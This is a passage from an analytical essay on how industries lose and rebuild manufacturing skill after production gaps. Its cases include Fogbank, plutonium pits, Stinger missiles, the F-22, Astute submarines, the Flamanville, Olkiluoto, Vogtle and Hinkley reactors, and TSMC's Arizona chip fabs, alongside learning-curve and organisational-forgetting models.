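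For *Knowledge transfer*, Bartman (2021) interviewed five former Rocky Flats employees who had gone on to work at Los Alamos. One of them, the metallurgist David Olivas, had joined Rocky Flats 43 years earlier, in 1978, and managed its plutonium metalworking. He retired from Los Alamos in 2006 but came back as a contractor, mainly to pass on what he knew. Another, Frank Gibbs, had just retired. The laboratory began its current expansion while such people were still available, but it could not have waited much longer.

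Los Alamos had never entirely lost the skill. It made about 30 pits for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011, then stopped. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) describes how the mishandling of plutonium rods in 2011 led to a shutdown of several years and the resignation of safety officers. The country had regained the capability at some expense, and it lapsed again within a few years.

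Since 2018 the NNSA has planned to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025), a table by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, compares such promises with the results. In March 2022 the agency expected Los Alamos to finish the first pit under this plan in 2023 and make 30 in 2026. A year later it had postponed the 30-pit target to late 2030, and estimated only a 50% chance of making that many in any given year.

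In October 2024 Los Alamos finished that first pit, for a new warhead called the W87-1. Salem (2026), in *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives*, quotes the laboratory's director as saying that it has since met all its targets, but the number of pits is classified. Officials now hope for 100 in total by 2028. Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* reports that the second plant is at an early stage of construction and that the NNSA expects to finish it between late 2031 and mid-2035. Its main building alone has a budget of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

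Pit production has taken far longer than Fogbank and cost hundreds of times as much, although its engineers had better records and more teachers. Most of the money is for buildings and equipment that can handle plutonium safely, which a country that had closed its only large plant would need even if it had lost no expertise. The planning has also been poor. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that the agency still has no integrated schedule for its plutonium work, which GAO first asked for in 2020.

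The need for new pits hasn't been urgent either. Existing pits are roughly 37 to 48 years old, and government advisers concluded in 2006 that most would last at least 100 years. Spaulding and Asplund argue that the agency should slow down, because haste endangers workers and the stockpile doesn't need so many pits. A long-lived stock gives a country time to relearn a skill, but also makes it easy to delay until the people who could teach it have gone.

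### The Stinger and the F-22

Demand for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, returned suddenly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States sent large numbers from its own stocks. The Pentagon had not bought any for about 18 years, although small foreign orders had kept some production going. In May 2022, the Pentagon ordered 1,300 from the manufacturer, Raytheon, for $624 million.

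Some of the electronic parts were no longer on sale, so Raytheon had to redesign part of the Stinger missile's seeker. In June 2023 Wes Kremer, the company's president, said it had brought back retired employees in their 70s to teach new workers how to build Stingers, and staff were pulling old test equipment out of warehouses. Raytheon could have automated some of the handwork, but the military would have had to approve the changed design, which would have taken longer than teaching people the old method. The company did not expect to deliver the missiles until 2026, about four years after the order.

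If the war had begun 15 years later, Raytheon would have had few or no such retirees to call. It would still have had drawings, test equipment and thousands of finished missiles to take apart. Raytheon had no reason to try working from those alone, so nobody knows how much longer the job would have taken.

The Air Force prepared for a possible restart of F-22 fighter production. When Lockheed Martin finished the last aircraft in 2011, the government put tens of thousands of tools into storage, and the company recorded its work instructions, including videos of workers explaining how they did difficult jobs. The recordings were an attempt to make the workers' tacit knowledge explicit while they were still at work.

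In 2017 the Air Force told Congress that building 194 more F-22s would cost an estimated $50 billion, including about $9.9 billion for preparations before regular production. Those preparations included about $1.2 billion to refurbish or replace tools and about $5.8 billion to redesign parts of the aircraft. Each new F-22 would cost over $200 million, compared with about $137 million for the last ones built, though some of the difference is inflation. The Air Force decided not to restart production, so nobody has found out whether a new workforce could learn the job from the videos.

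The redesign would cost so much because Lockheed had bought parts from roughly a thousand suppliers, and some of their electronics were obsolete. The Air Force could store the tools for assembling the aircraft, but that would not preserve the industry that made its electronics. Even complete instructions become less useful as the parts they refer to disappear.

| Product | Main production ended | What remained | Cost of restarting | Status |
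|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 1989 | Few records, a pilot plant, almost no experienced staff | $69 million over budget | Usable material since 2008 |
| Plutonium pits | 1989 | Extensive records, some experienced staff | $23.5 billion for one building | About 30 pits from 2007 to 2011; first pit for the W87-1 warhead in 2024; second plant due by 2035 |
| Stinger | Early 2000s for US orders | Drawings, test equipment, retirees, some foreign production | $624 million for 1,300 missiles | Deliveries of the 2022 order expected from 2026 |
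| F-22 | 2011 | Stored tools, written and filmed instructions | Estimated $50 billion for 194 aircraft | Never restarted |

The costs cover different things, so we can't use them to rank the four cases by how much knowledge the makers had lost. Fogbank comes closest to testing whether people can restart production without teachers, and that effort succeeded. But Fogbank is a single material, which a team could make in small batches, discarding any that failed.

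### Organisational forgetting

Economists have tried to measure how fast factories lose experience. They start from the learning curve, which describes how the labour needed for each unit falls as a factory makes more of them. Organisational forgetting is the reverse, a decline in accumulated experience that shows up as rising labour or cost per unit after output slows or stops. A simple formula combines the two:

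Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

E is the factory's stock of experience, measured in units of output, and q is the number of units it made in the previous period. The fraction δ is the share of old experience that it carries forward. If δ is 1, the factory forgets nothing, and its experience equals everything it has ever made. If δ is 0.9 and the factory makes nothing, it loses a tenth of its remaining experience in each period. The labour needed for one unit is then

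L = A × E⁻ᵇ

where A is the labour needed when E is 1, and b determines how much experience helps. In a factory that needs 20% less labour per unit each time its experience doubles, b is about 0.32.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this idea in 1990 to the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They estimated a δ of about 0.75 a month, so a yard that stopped building would have only 3% of its experience left after a year. They also found that yards that began later were more productive from the start, so they benefited from what others had learned.

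Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner, found much slower forgetting. Lockheed built 250 of them, and the labour needed for each one rose again after orders slumped in the 1970s. An ordinary learning curve can't explain that rise, because it depends on total output to date, which never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its production experience from one month to the next, which leaves 61% after a year.

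In 2007 Peter Thompson challenged the Liberty ship estimate, using fuller data from the same shipbuilding programme to calculate a forgetting rate of only around 4% to 6% a month. Such estimates are easily skewed because other changes can look like forgetting. A yard that takes on less able workers or switches to a different type of ship may need more labour per ship even if no knowledge has been lost. The last column of the table below shows what each estimate implies for a factory where b is 0.32.

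| Estimate | δ per month | Experience left after a year without output | Labour per unit after that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 0.75 | 3% | 3.0 times as much |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 0.94 to 0.96 | 48% to 61% | 1.2 to 1.3 times as much |
| L-1011, Benkard | 0.96 | 61% | 1.2 times as much |

To see what a longer pause would do, suppose a factory makes 16 pumps a month and has a δ of 0.96. Its experience eventually settles at 400 pumps' worth, because at that level it loses 16 pumps' worth each month and gains 16. If each pump then takes 1,000 hours of labour and b is 0.32, the first pump must have taken about 6,900 hours.

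If the factory stops for one year, its experience falls to 245 and the next pump takes about 1,170 hours. If it stops for ten years, its experience falls to 3 and the next pump takes about 4,840 hours. At $50 an hour, the labour for one pump would cost $242,000 after the ten-year stop, up from $50,000 before it.

The factory then recovers quickly if it has steady orders. After a year of making 16 pumps a month, it needs about 1,350 hours per pump, and after five years about 1,030. Pumps made in the first year take about twice the old labour on average. This assumes the factory can hire nearly five times its old workforce for the first month. With fewer workers, it would make fewer pumps and learn more slowly.

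On these figures, the extra labour after even a long pause is a serious but temporary expense. But the calculation leaves out most of what made the weapons restarts difficult. It assumes that the building, machines and suppliers are still there, whereas the NNSA had to build a new factory and Raytheon had to replace parts that nobody sold any more. It also assumes that the first new unit works and just costs more to make, but the first new Fogbank did not work until the engineers changed the process.

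The formula also treats all experience as equally easy to lose, although a factory might still have its drawings a century after its best welder leaves. Neither the Liberty yards nor Lockheed restarted after decades with an entirely new workforce, so a monthly rate of loss from either is weak evidence of how much expertise would remain after 30 years.

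## Nuclear plants and submarines after a gap in construction

The engineers who relearned how to make Fogbank could throw away a bad batch and try again, but nobody can do that with a submarine or a nuclear reactor. Thousands of people in hundreds of firms design, forge, weld, wire and inspect its parts, and if an important weld is bad, workers have to cut it out of a nearly finished machine.

Several countries have tried to build nuclear plants or submarines after a construction gap, a period of years in which an industry builds none of a complex product, so its workforce and suppliers disperse. Most ended up with a working plant or submarine, so the gap had not permanently destroyed the capability. But the projects ran many years late, and some cost four times as much as planned. New designs, changed regulations and poor management can also cause delays and overruns, so it is hard to say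 how much was due to lost skill.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain signed the contract for its Astute attack submarines in March 1997, almost 20 years after designing its previous class, the Vanguard. By then the Cold War had ended, and the government had cut both military spending and its own technical staff. The American research organisation RAND studied the consequences for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011).

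The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had shrunk from more than 13,000 employees to about 3,000. Some of its designers had worked on a naval tanker and amphibious ships, but these are much simpler than a nuclear submarine. The yard had lost much of its knowledge of how to plan the work and check its quality. It had not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17. The ministry expected to reuse many parts from older submarines, but most were no longer available, and many suppliers had left the industry. The ministry had also cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four, so it had little idea how badly the work was going.

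Barrow's craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail, relying on experience to decide how to do the work. Astute's designers used three-dimensional software that could specify each step, potentially replacing missing tacit knowledge with explicit instructions. But the software needed extensive changes before it could handle a densely packed submarine, and few British designers had used anything like it. Construction started when few drawings were finished. The detailed drawings that arrived later conflicted with the craftsmen's habits and caused further delays.

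By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late, and the ministry turned to Electric Boat, which designs and builds American nuclear submarines. From 2003 about 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, around a dozen in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard to fit equipment into sections of the hull while the sections stood on end. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director. The first submarine entered service in August 2010. British auditors estimated in 2009 that it was 57 months late and that the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price.

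Lost skill was only one cause. The ministry chose GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. The losing bidder owned the Barrow yard, and its bid had allowed for rising costs at suppliers that had not made submarine equipment for many years. One RAND interviewee called its proposal "an expensive and dull design". During negotiations, GEC Marconi cut its reserve for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. The contract also paid for installing set amounts of pipe and cable, so workers put them in before the design was complete and later had to remove them. Meanwhile, the yard changed owners three times in less than five years.

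RAND criticizes the ministry and the company for failing to foresee the gap's effects and budget for them, but it does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap. RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005) had already warned that the effect of the gap would be difficult to separate from that of Astute's other problems.

American experience supports that caution. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), RAND compared overruns on several submarine designs. Astute's design took 84% longer than planned and cost 112% more. The design of the American Seawolf class took 107% longer and cost 212% more, although its designers had no gap before starting it. The design of the next American class, the Virginia, overran by 12% on both measures.

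### Keeping designers or rebuilding the team

RAND did the 2007 study mainly to find out whether it is cheaper to pay designers through a gap or to let them go and recruit again later. The US Navy was about to have no new submarine design under way for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines. RAND simulated how designers at the two American yards would join, gain experience and leave. It assumed the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years and 35 million hours of work.

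Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, estimated that if Electric Boat kept only the designers it needed for its remaining work, the next design would take about three years longer. Keeping at least 800 designers throughout the gap would prevent the delay and reduce the total cost by about 10%, even after paying those who had too little to do. At the other yard, Newport News, the best number was 1,050 and the saving was 36%. Both numbers include the designers each yard would need anyway, so the Navy would be paying for fewer spare designers than these totals.

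Keeping submarine designers employed through a gap in design work saves more when the gap is longer. If the new design started in 2018, keeping them would save around 30% at Electric Boat and over 40% at Newport News. If it started in 2009, the saving might be close to zero. The cheapest option would be to start early and spread the work over 20 years. This would save a further 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News, because the designers would do useful work during the gap.

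The simulation can't show whether a loss could become permanent, because it assumes that a yard can always rebuild its team, however few designers remain. That assumption is most doubtful for the roughly 10% of technical skills that take ten years on the job to develop. RAND also warns that designers may not keep their skills if they spend a gap in construction working on designs that nobody builds.

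RAND estimated in 2005 that keeping a core of 200 submarine designers in Britain would cost perhaps £15 million a year. The £1.35 billion overrun on Astute would have covered that cost for 90 years. Even if the gap caused only a tenth of the overrun, that share would have covered nine years. But preserving the whole capability would have cost far more than keeping the designers, because Barrow also lost thousands of craftsmen and the suppliers lost people too.

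Rebuilding a team is still easier than creating one. RAND's 2007 study cites earlier research on 11 aircraft programmes that restarted production after a break. The makers delivered their first aircraft 10 to 40 months after the restart, sooner than in a new programme. That aircraft took less labour than the first one they had ever built, but more than the last one before the break, as one would expect if organisations forget skills.

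### Olkiluoto and Flamanville

In 2003 the French company Areva and the German company Siemens won a contract for a reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland. They offered to build a new model, the EPR, in 48 months for €3 billion. EDF, the French electricity company, started building its own EPR at Flamanville in Normandy in December 2007 and expected to finish in 54 months for €3.3 billion.

Olkiluoto 3 began regular production in April 2023, after about 17 and a half years of construction, and cost around €11 billion. EDF connected Flamanville 3 to the grid in December 2024, after 17 years. EDF put the construction cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, excluding interest.

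EDF's chairman had asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what went wrong. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) draws on about 70 interviews and EDF's internal documents. France had started building its previous reactor in 1991, 16 years before Flamanville. Its nuclear industry had plenty of maintenance work in between, but Folz found that this had not preserved the skills needed for construction. Experienced specialists had retired, and others had lost expertise they no longer used.

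EDF had become worse at managing large projects, and its engineers sometimes issued specifications that no manufacturer could meet. Inspectors were so busy with paperwork that they paid too little attention to the manual work they were supposed to check. Qualified welders were scarce. Folz singles out the Saint-Marcel factory of Areva's reactor business, now called Framatome, which had lost much of its know-how because of a long period with little work.

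The failures included the following:

- **Concrete.** Cracks appeared in the base of the building, and workers had left out some of the steel that should have tied the reinforcement together. This cost about three months.
- **The steel lining.** Welders did poor work where pipes passed through the lining, and another firm had to repair it. Together with specifications for flatness that nobody could meet, this cost about 11 months.
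- **The crane.** Inspectors approved the welds on the supports for the crane above the reactor, but many were defective. A new company had to make a different design, which took more than a year.
- **The reactor vessel.** In 2010 Areva found defects in 80% of the welds that attached fittings to the vessel's lid. Repairs lasted until 2015.
- **The steam pipes.** About 50 welds fell short of the promised quality. Eight more were in the containment wall, where they were hard to reach, and the safety regulator refused to let EDF leave them as they were.
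- **Supplier quality.** In 2015 inspections revealed many lapses in how the forge at Le Creusot had made and checked heavy steel parts.

Members of the French parliament also examined the welds in 2019 and concluded that the defects came partly from a loss of industrial skill (Assemblée nationale, *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*).

EDF had started building before finishing the design. Its managers thought they had done 40% of the design work when construction began, and expected all of it to take five million hours. It took more than 20 million, and the engineers made about 4,500 changes. Contractors sometimes had to redo equipment they had already installed.

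At Olkiluoto, Areva and Siemens also started building before much of the detailed design was finished. Finland's nuclear regulator investigated in 2006 after problems with the concrete base and with the steel lining, which a subcontractor with no nuclear experience was making. The companies later spent years in dispute over the reactor's control system.

### Vogtle and Hinkley Point C

When construction of Vogtle 3 and 4 began in Georgia in 2013, no American company had completed a reactor begun after the late 1970s. The owners expected the two reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 and to cost about $14 billion. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost about $35 billion, including financing.

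The design, Westinghouse's AP1000, was new to the United States and again incomplete when work began. Westinghouse planned to save time by having factories make large sections for assembly on site, but a factory in Louisiana delivered many of them late, with defective welds or missing paperwork. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The owners' nuclear operating company then took over the project and hired Bechtel, an American engineering firm, to manage construction. Even so, electricians had to redo a large amount of cabling in unit 3 in 2021.

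Britain began building its last reactor of the twentieth century, Sizewell B, in the late 1980s. In 2016 EDF agreed to build two EPRs at Hinkley Point C for £18 billion, with the first due to start in 2025. The National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026) puts Hinkley's expected delay at five to seven years and its cost overrun at around 100%. *Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Stop Sizewell C, cites a February 2026 *Guardian* report that Hinkley's start had slipped to 2030 and its cost had risen to £35 billion.

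| Project | Years since the country last began one | Cost compared with plan | Delay | Source of outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astute | Almost 20 | 1.5 times | Almost 5 years | Electric Boat (United States) |
| Olkiluoto 3 | About 30 | Nearly 4 times | About 14 years | French and German builders |
| Flamanville 3 | 16 | 4 times | About 12 years | Experience from China's EPRs |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | About 35 | 2.5 times | About 7 years | Bechtel; experience from China's AP1000s |
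| Hinkley Point C | About 30 | About twice | 5 to 7 years expected | EDF and its French suppliers |

The length of the gap does not predict the overrun well. Flamanville had the shortest gap in the table and the worst cost overrun, while Vogtle had the longest gap and a smaller overrun than either Flamanville or Olkiluoto. The costs are not strictly comparable, because Vogtle's include interest and Flamanville's do not. Including interest also makes every delay look more expensive, since the owners pay it for years before they can sell any electricity.

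All five projects could draw on people who had recently built something similar, usually in another country. Chipmakers moving production to a new country also rely on foreign firms as teachers. If every country had handed its shipbuilding to AI at the same time, Britain would have had no experienced foreign builder like Electric Boat to ask for help.

### How much of the overrun came from lost skill

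EDF tried to divide Flamanville's extra cost by cause, using the estimate current in 2015. Folz calls the result imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, and it mixes prices from different years. Combining its figures for contracts and for engineering gives a total overrun of about €7.2 billion, divided roughly as follows:

| Cause | Share of overrun |
|---|---|
| More material and work than expected | 33% |
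| Mishaps and the difficulties of a first reactor | 31% |
| Delays | 22% |
| Changes in regulation | 14% |

None of these categories is specifically for lost skill. Bad welding would mostly count as a mishap or a delay, so lost skill can probably explain at most about half the overrun and part of the later increases. Some of the rest may also come from inexperience, because a company that had recently built a reactor would have been less likely to underestimate how much concrete and pipe it needed.

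Measuring Flamanville against its original schedule also overstates the delay. Experienced teams built the N4, France's last reactor type before the gap, and they still took 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading at the first reactor and 98 months at the last. EDF therefore had no good reason to expect that it could build a larger and more complicated reactor in 54 months. Flamanville took about 197 months, between four and a half and eight years longer than those two N4 reactors.

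The best available comparison is Taishan in southern China, where builders who had never stopped constructing reactors completed two EPRs in 102 and 108 months, measured from first concrete to fuel loading. Folz credits this partly to about 20 years of regular construction, which had given China a growing pool of qualified people, especially welders. The two reactors together cost about €12.35 billion, almost the same as EDF's 2019 estimate for Flamanville alone, though Chinese wages are lower.

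Flamanville therefore took nearly eight years longer to build than Taishan, which has the same basic design. But Taishan had other advantages. Its builders started almost two years after Flamanville and could learn from early mistakes there and in Finland. They were building two reactors on the same site, so when a part for the first was faulty, they could use the one meant for the second. They had plenty of room, and the managers and many engineers worked on site from the beginning. Flamanville's site was cramped, and EDF did not appoint a full-time project director until 2015. Lost skill therefore probably explains only part of the difference in construction time.

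Taishan was also late. Its builders planned to finish each reactor in 52 months but took 110 and 113 months to bring them into commercial operation, and they went about 60% over budget. A new design can evidently double construction time even when the workforce has been building reactors regularly. South Korea, which also kept building, had to replace control cables at two new reactors in 2013 after investigators discovered forged test certificates, so supplier quality can be poor even without a gap in construction.

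Regulation had a smaller effect. French rules for nuclear pressure equipment changed in 2005, and manufacturers and officials argued for years over how to apply them. Folz concludes that other rule changes, including those after the Fukushima accident in 2011, mattered much less. EDF says that British rules required about 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, which increased the amount of steel by 35% and concrete by 25%.

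### Whether the next one is easier

If lost skill is a large part of the problem, builders should improve once they have relearned it. The French N4 reactors fit this, since the last took 44 months less to build than the first. At Vogtle, the builders spent about three months testing unit 3 at full temperature and pressure before loading fuel, and about six weeks on the same tests at unit 4. They loaded fuel 15 months after the tests ended at unit 3, and less than four months after they ended at unit 4.

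Each Vogtle reactor took almost ten and a half years from first concrete to commercial operation. At Hinkley Point C, EDF says that crews are doing much of the work on the second reactor 20% to 30% faster than on the first. But they lifted the dome onto the first reactor building about four and a half years after finishing its base, and onto the second about five years after finishing its base. Such dates can hide faster work, because a builder may take crews off the second reactor to help with the first. A company that builds two reactors almost at once also has little time to apply lessons from the first to the second.

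Britain's next plant, Sizewell C, will be a better test, because EDF's engineers can reuse 85% of the design they completed for Hinkley Point C. The National Audit Office's *Government adopts novel finance structure for Sizewell C* describes the plans as much more advanced than Hinkley's were at the same stage, and says the new plant should cost less to build. Members of Parliament on the Public Accounts Committee are less confident. Their report *Sizewell C* (2026) puts the cost at £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion and completion between 2039 and 2043, and notes that nobody has built a comparable plant on time and on budget.

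Saint-Marcel, the factory that Folz criticised, is making the reactor vessels for Sizewell C. Pashby (2026), in *More issues reported during manufacture of Sizewell C’s reactor vessels*, writes that British inspectors who visited in April 2026 found more reports of work failing to meet requirements than there had been during production for Hinkley. Staff may have become more willing to report problems, but the factory has had several years of steady work since 2019, so one might have hoped for fewer problems.

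Folz recommended that France commit to a stable, long-term building programme, so that suppliers would have a reason to invest and recruit. According to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*, the finance minister gave EDF a month to produce a plan to fix problems such as skills shortages. EDF now intends to build six reactors of a revised design, the EPR2, starting in 2027. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, France’s auditor warns* (2026) reports that their estimated cost has risen from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion in 2020 prices. Each reactor would cost about €12 billion, only slightly less than Flamanville, so EDF is not counting on experience to make reactors cheap again. The auditor also thinks EDF may struggle to raise the money. If EDF has to stop after two or three reactors, the industry could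 face another gap in construction.

The Barrow yard has had steady submarine work since the 1990s but still needs to build faster. *UK pledges to double nuclear attack submarine force* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) gave late 2026 as the date for the seventh and last Astute to enter service, an average of about one submarine every 32 months since the first. The government wants 12 successors, one every 18 months, and is doubling the size of the yard's fabrication facility. Matthew Savill, a defence analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), expects this to require significant investment in both people and buildings.

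## Bringing semiconductor manufacturing back from abroad

Electric Boat could help Britain with the Astute submarines because American yards had kept building submarines while British ones had stopped. The United States itself needed help to make advanced computer chips. In 2022 it made none of the most advanced chips, while Taiwan made 90% of them, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, has since opened a factory in Arizona and is building more.

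A chip factory, or fab, needs very pure gases and chemicals, machines from several countries, people who can repair the machines at night, and other plants to turn the finished silicon into usable parts. A country that wants to make chips again therefore has to rebuild or borrow a network of firms.

### The industrial commons

Pisano and Shih (2009), in *Restoring American Competitiveness*, call such a network an industrial commons, after the pasture that villagers once shared. It consists of a region's suppliers, skilled workers, toolmakers and know-how, which many firms draw on. Shih explains in Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih* that companies let these capabilities go because they didn't matter to each company individually at the time.

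A commons tends to stay in one place, because know-how spreads between firms mainly when people change jobs, which they usually do locally. If one large firm moves its production abroad and cuts its costs, its rivals have to follow. Experienced workers then leave the region, students avoid the field, and suppliers lose too many customers to stay. By the time a firm wants to bring the work back, the suppliers it needs may have gone, although managers often say they can reverse outsourcing if it goes badly.

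Pisano and Shih's main example is the notebook computer. In the late 1980s American computer makers began paying firms in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble their circuit boards. This seemed safe because the Americans kept the designs and sent detailed specifications. But the contractors earned very little on each board, so they looked for more valuable work and persuaded their customers to let them assemble more of each computer, and eventually all of it. Since many of the parts came from Asia anyway, they took over buying them too. Next they did the detailed engineering, while the Americans still decided what the product should be. Notebook designers have to consult the factory constantly, so the contractors gradually took over the rest of the design. By 2009 they were designing and making virtually all Windows notebooks.

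The same process can also stop a country from making future products. Process engineers, who work out how to manufacture things, need daily contact with a production line. Without these engineers, a country struggles to develop new manufacturing methods and the products that depend on them. Amazon designed the Kindle 2 e-reader in California, and its screen technology came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the screen itself came from Taiwan, because making it required skills that manufacturers had developed by producing flat-panel displays.

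Rechargeable battery manufacturing followed consumer electronics to Asia, so General Motors had to get the battery for its Volt electric car from South Korea. Pisano and Shih expected A123, an American company trying to revive battery manufacturing, to struggle, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. The United States has gained large battery factories since then, but Japanese and South Korean companies own many of them wholly or partly.

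### Designing chips without making them

Chips are the best counterexample to the thesis that design follows manufacturing abroad. In 2009 Pisano and Shih listed the manufacture of "fabless" chips, which one company designs and another makes, among the industries that the United States had already lost. Yet the vast majority of TSMC's customers for its most advanced chips are American, including AMD, Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to NIST, a US government agency. Pisano and Shih also wondered how long Apple could keep its design work in the United States, and it still does that work there seventeen years later.

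Chip designers can work far from the factory partly because TSMC gives them a process design kit, a set of files describing what its production line can make and how the circuits will behave. The kit records enough of TSMC's knowledge that a designer in California can use the line without knowing how to run it. Notebook makers had nothing equivalent. Pisano and Shih later allowed for this difference in their book *Producing Prosperity* (2012), which argues that separating design from manufacturing does the most harm where designers cannot fully specify a product without knowing how a factory will make it.

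The economist Christina Romer, a former adviser to President Obama, raised a broader objection in the *New York Times* in 2012. She accepted that neighbouring firms may learn from one another, but thought there was too little evidence of this to justify favouring manufacturing over other industries.

The success of American chip design is only partly reassuring for a society that relies on AI. People might keep designing products for decades using design kits that AI systems wrote for AI-run factories. They would keep a valuable skill, but nobody would know how to make the products.

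### TSMC's schedule in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Phoenix chip factory, a $12 billion project, in May 2020. By July 2026 the planned investment had grown to $265 billion, for what NIST describes as 12 fabrication and packaging plants. At a ceremony on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it remained $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

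| Fab | Generation of chip | First target | Later target | Outcome or current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | 2024 | 2025 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | By 2030 | No change | By 2030 |
| Fifth | Not announced | None | None | Construction began in December 2026 |

These generations' names no longer match the size of any feature on the chip, but a smaller number means a more advanced process. TSMC has also started initial work on a fourth fab.

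TSMC had trouble finding people who could install the equipment, and Fortune (2024) reports that workers also struggled with safety and management problems. The company therefore postponed full production at the first fab to 2025, but then started in the last quarter of 2024. It later moved up the schedule for the second fab because, as Focus Taiwan reports, American customers wanted chips sooner.

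These delays are short compared with the 12-year delay at the Flamanville reactor. TSMC had no gap in construction. It had recently built similar fabs in Taiwan, and it brought some of the same builders to Arizona. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, count five main construction firms there, three of them Taiwanese.

TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, about two years before it expects to sell chips from it. The equipment is due to be moved in during the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Engineers can then need up to a year to prove that the line works. Advanced chips now take more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only 37% of chips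 would work. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99% would increase that to 90%. Engineers therefore have to eliminate problems that would be too small to notice in most factories.

### Teaching the new workforce

In April 2021, long before the Arizona fab was ready, American recruits began arriving at TSMC's plant in Tainan, Taiwan. AmCham Taiwan reports that 600 of them were training there in 2022, on a programme of 12 to 18 months. That is 600 to 900 person-years of training, not counting their instructors' time. Many recruits had just left university, and most spoke no Chinese. TSMC had translated its systems into English, but translation errors sometimes made the work harder to learn.

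About 300 Taiwanese employees prepared to move to Arizona with them, including some of their supervisors, and more followed. Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) reports that TSMC Arizona had 3,000 staff by May 2025. More than half were American hires, and most of the rest were Taiwanese employees posted there temporarily to train the Americans.

The two groups did not always work well together. The news site Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and reported that TSMC struggled to reconcile Taiwanese and American working habits. Thirteen former employees sued the company, alleging an "anti-American culture". The Taiwanese staff also had to pass on a shared standard of how hard to work and how quickly to respond, which resembles what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. For example, Binil Starly, who runs a manufacturing school at Arizona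 State University, says TSMC expects engineers to come in at 2 a.m. if their machine breaks down.

Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025) reports that Arizona engineers still go to Taiwan to learn how to make 3 nm and 2 nm chips. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) says that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers are nearing the end of three-year assignments. TSMC may extend some of these assignments. If most of the Taiwanese engineers go home and the fab runs as well as before, that will be much better evidence that the Americans have acquired the skill than anything the fab has achieved so far.

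### Yields and costs

Yield is the share of chips that work. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, then in charge of TSMC Arizona, said that its early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't show that American engineers had become better than the Taiwanese engineers who taught them. TSMC had already been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for over two years, so it had perfected the process before transferring it. Arizona also started mostly with small chips, which tend to have higher yields.

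The size of a chip matters because a single defect can ruin it, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the yield is

Y = e⁻ᴬᴰ

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.1 per square centimetre. A chip of one square centimetre, roughly the size of the early Arizona chips, then has a yield of 90%. For a chip of eight square centimetres, like the largest Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Tainan, the same line has a yield of only 45%.

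More recent statements are also more modest. In July 2026 the City of Phoenix described the first fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. That still means a largely new workforce reached the standard of the world's best chipmaker within a few years.

TSMC's chips cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. Awesome Capital's *TSMC in Arizona* (2026) gives two outside estimates of the difference: 15%, from the Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee, and 30%, from the historian Chris Miller. Lee puts TSMC's profit margin at about 60%, so a chip that costs $100 to make sells for about $250. If that chip costs $115 to $130 to make in Arizona and sells at the same price, the margin falls to between 54% and 48%. Few manufacturers could absorb the extra cost so easily, but Lee expects TSMC to pass it on to customers anyway.

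TSMC Arizona lost about $1.25 billion over four years and then made a profit, which TrendForce puts at NT$16.14 billion (roughly US$500 million). The US government had committed $6.6 billion in grants, and the threat of tariffs gave TSMC another reason to invest.

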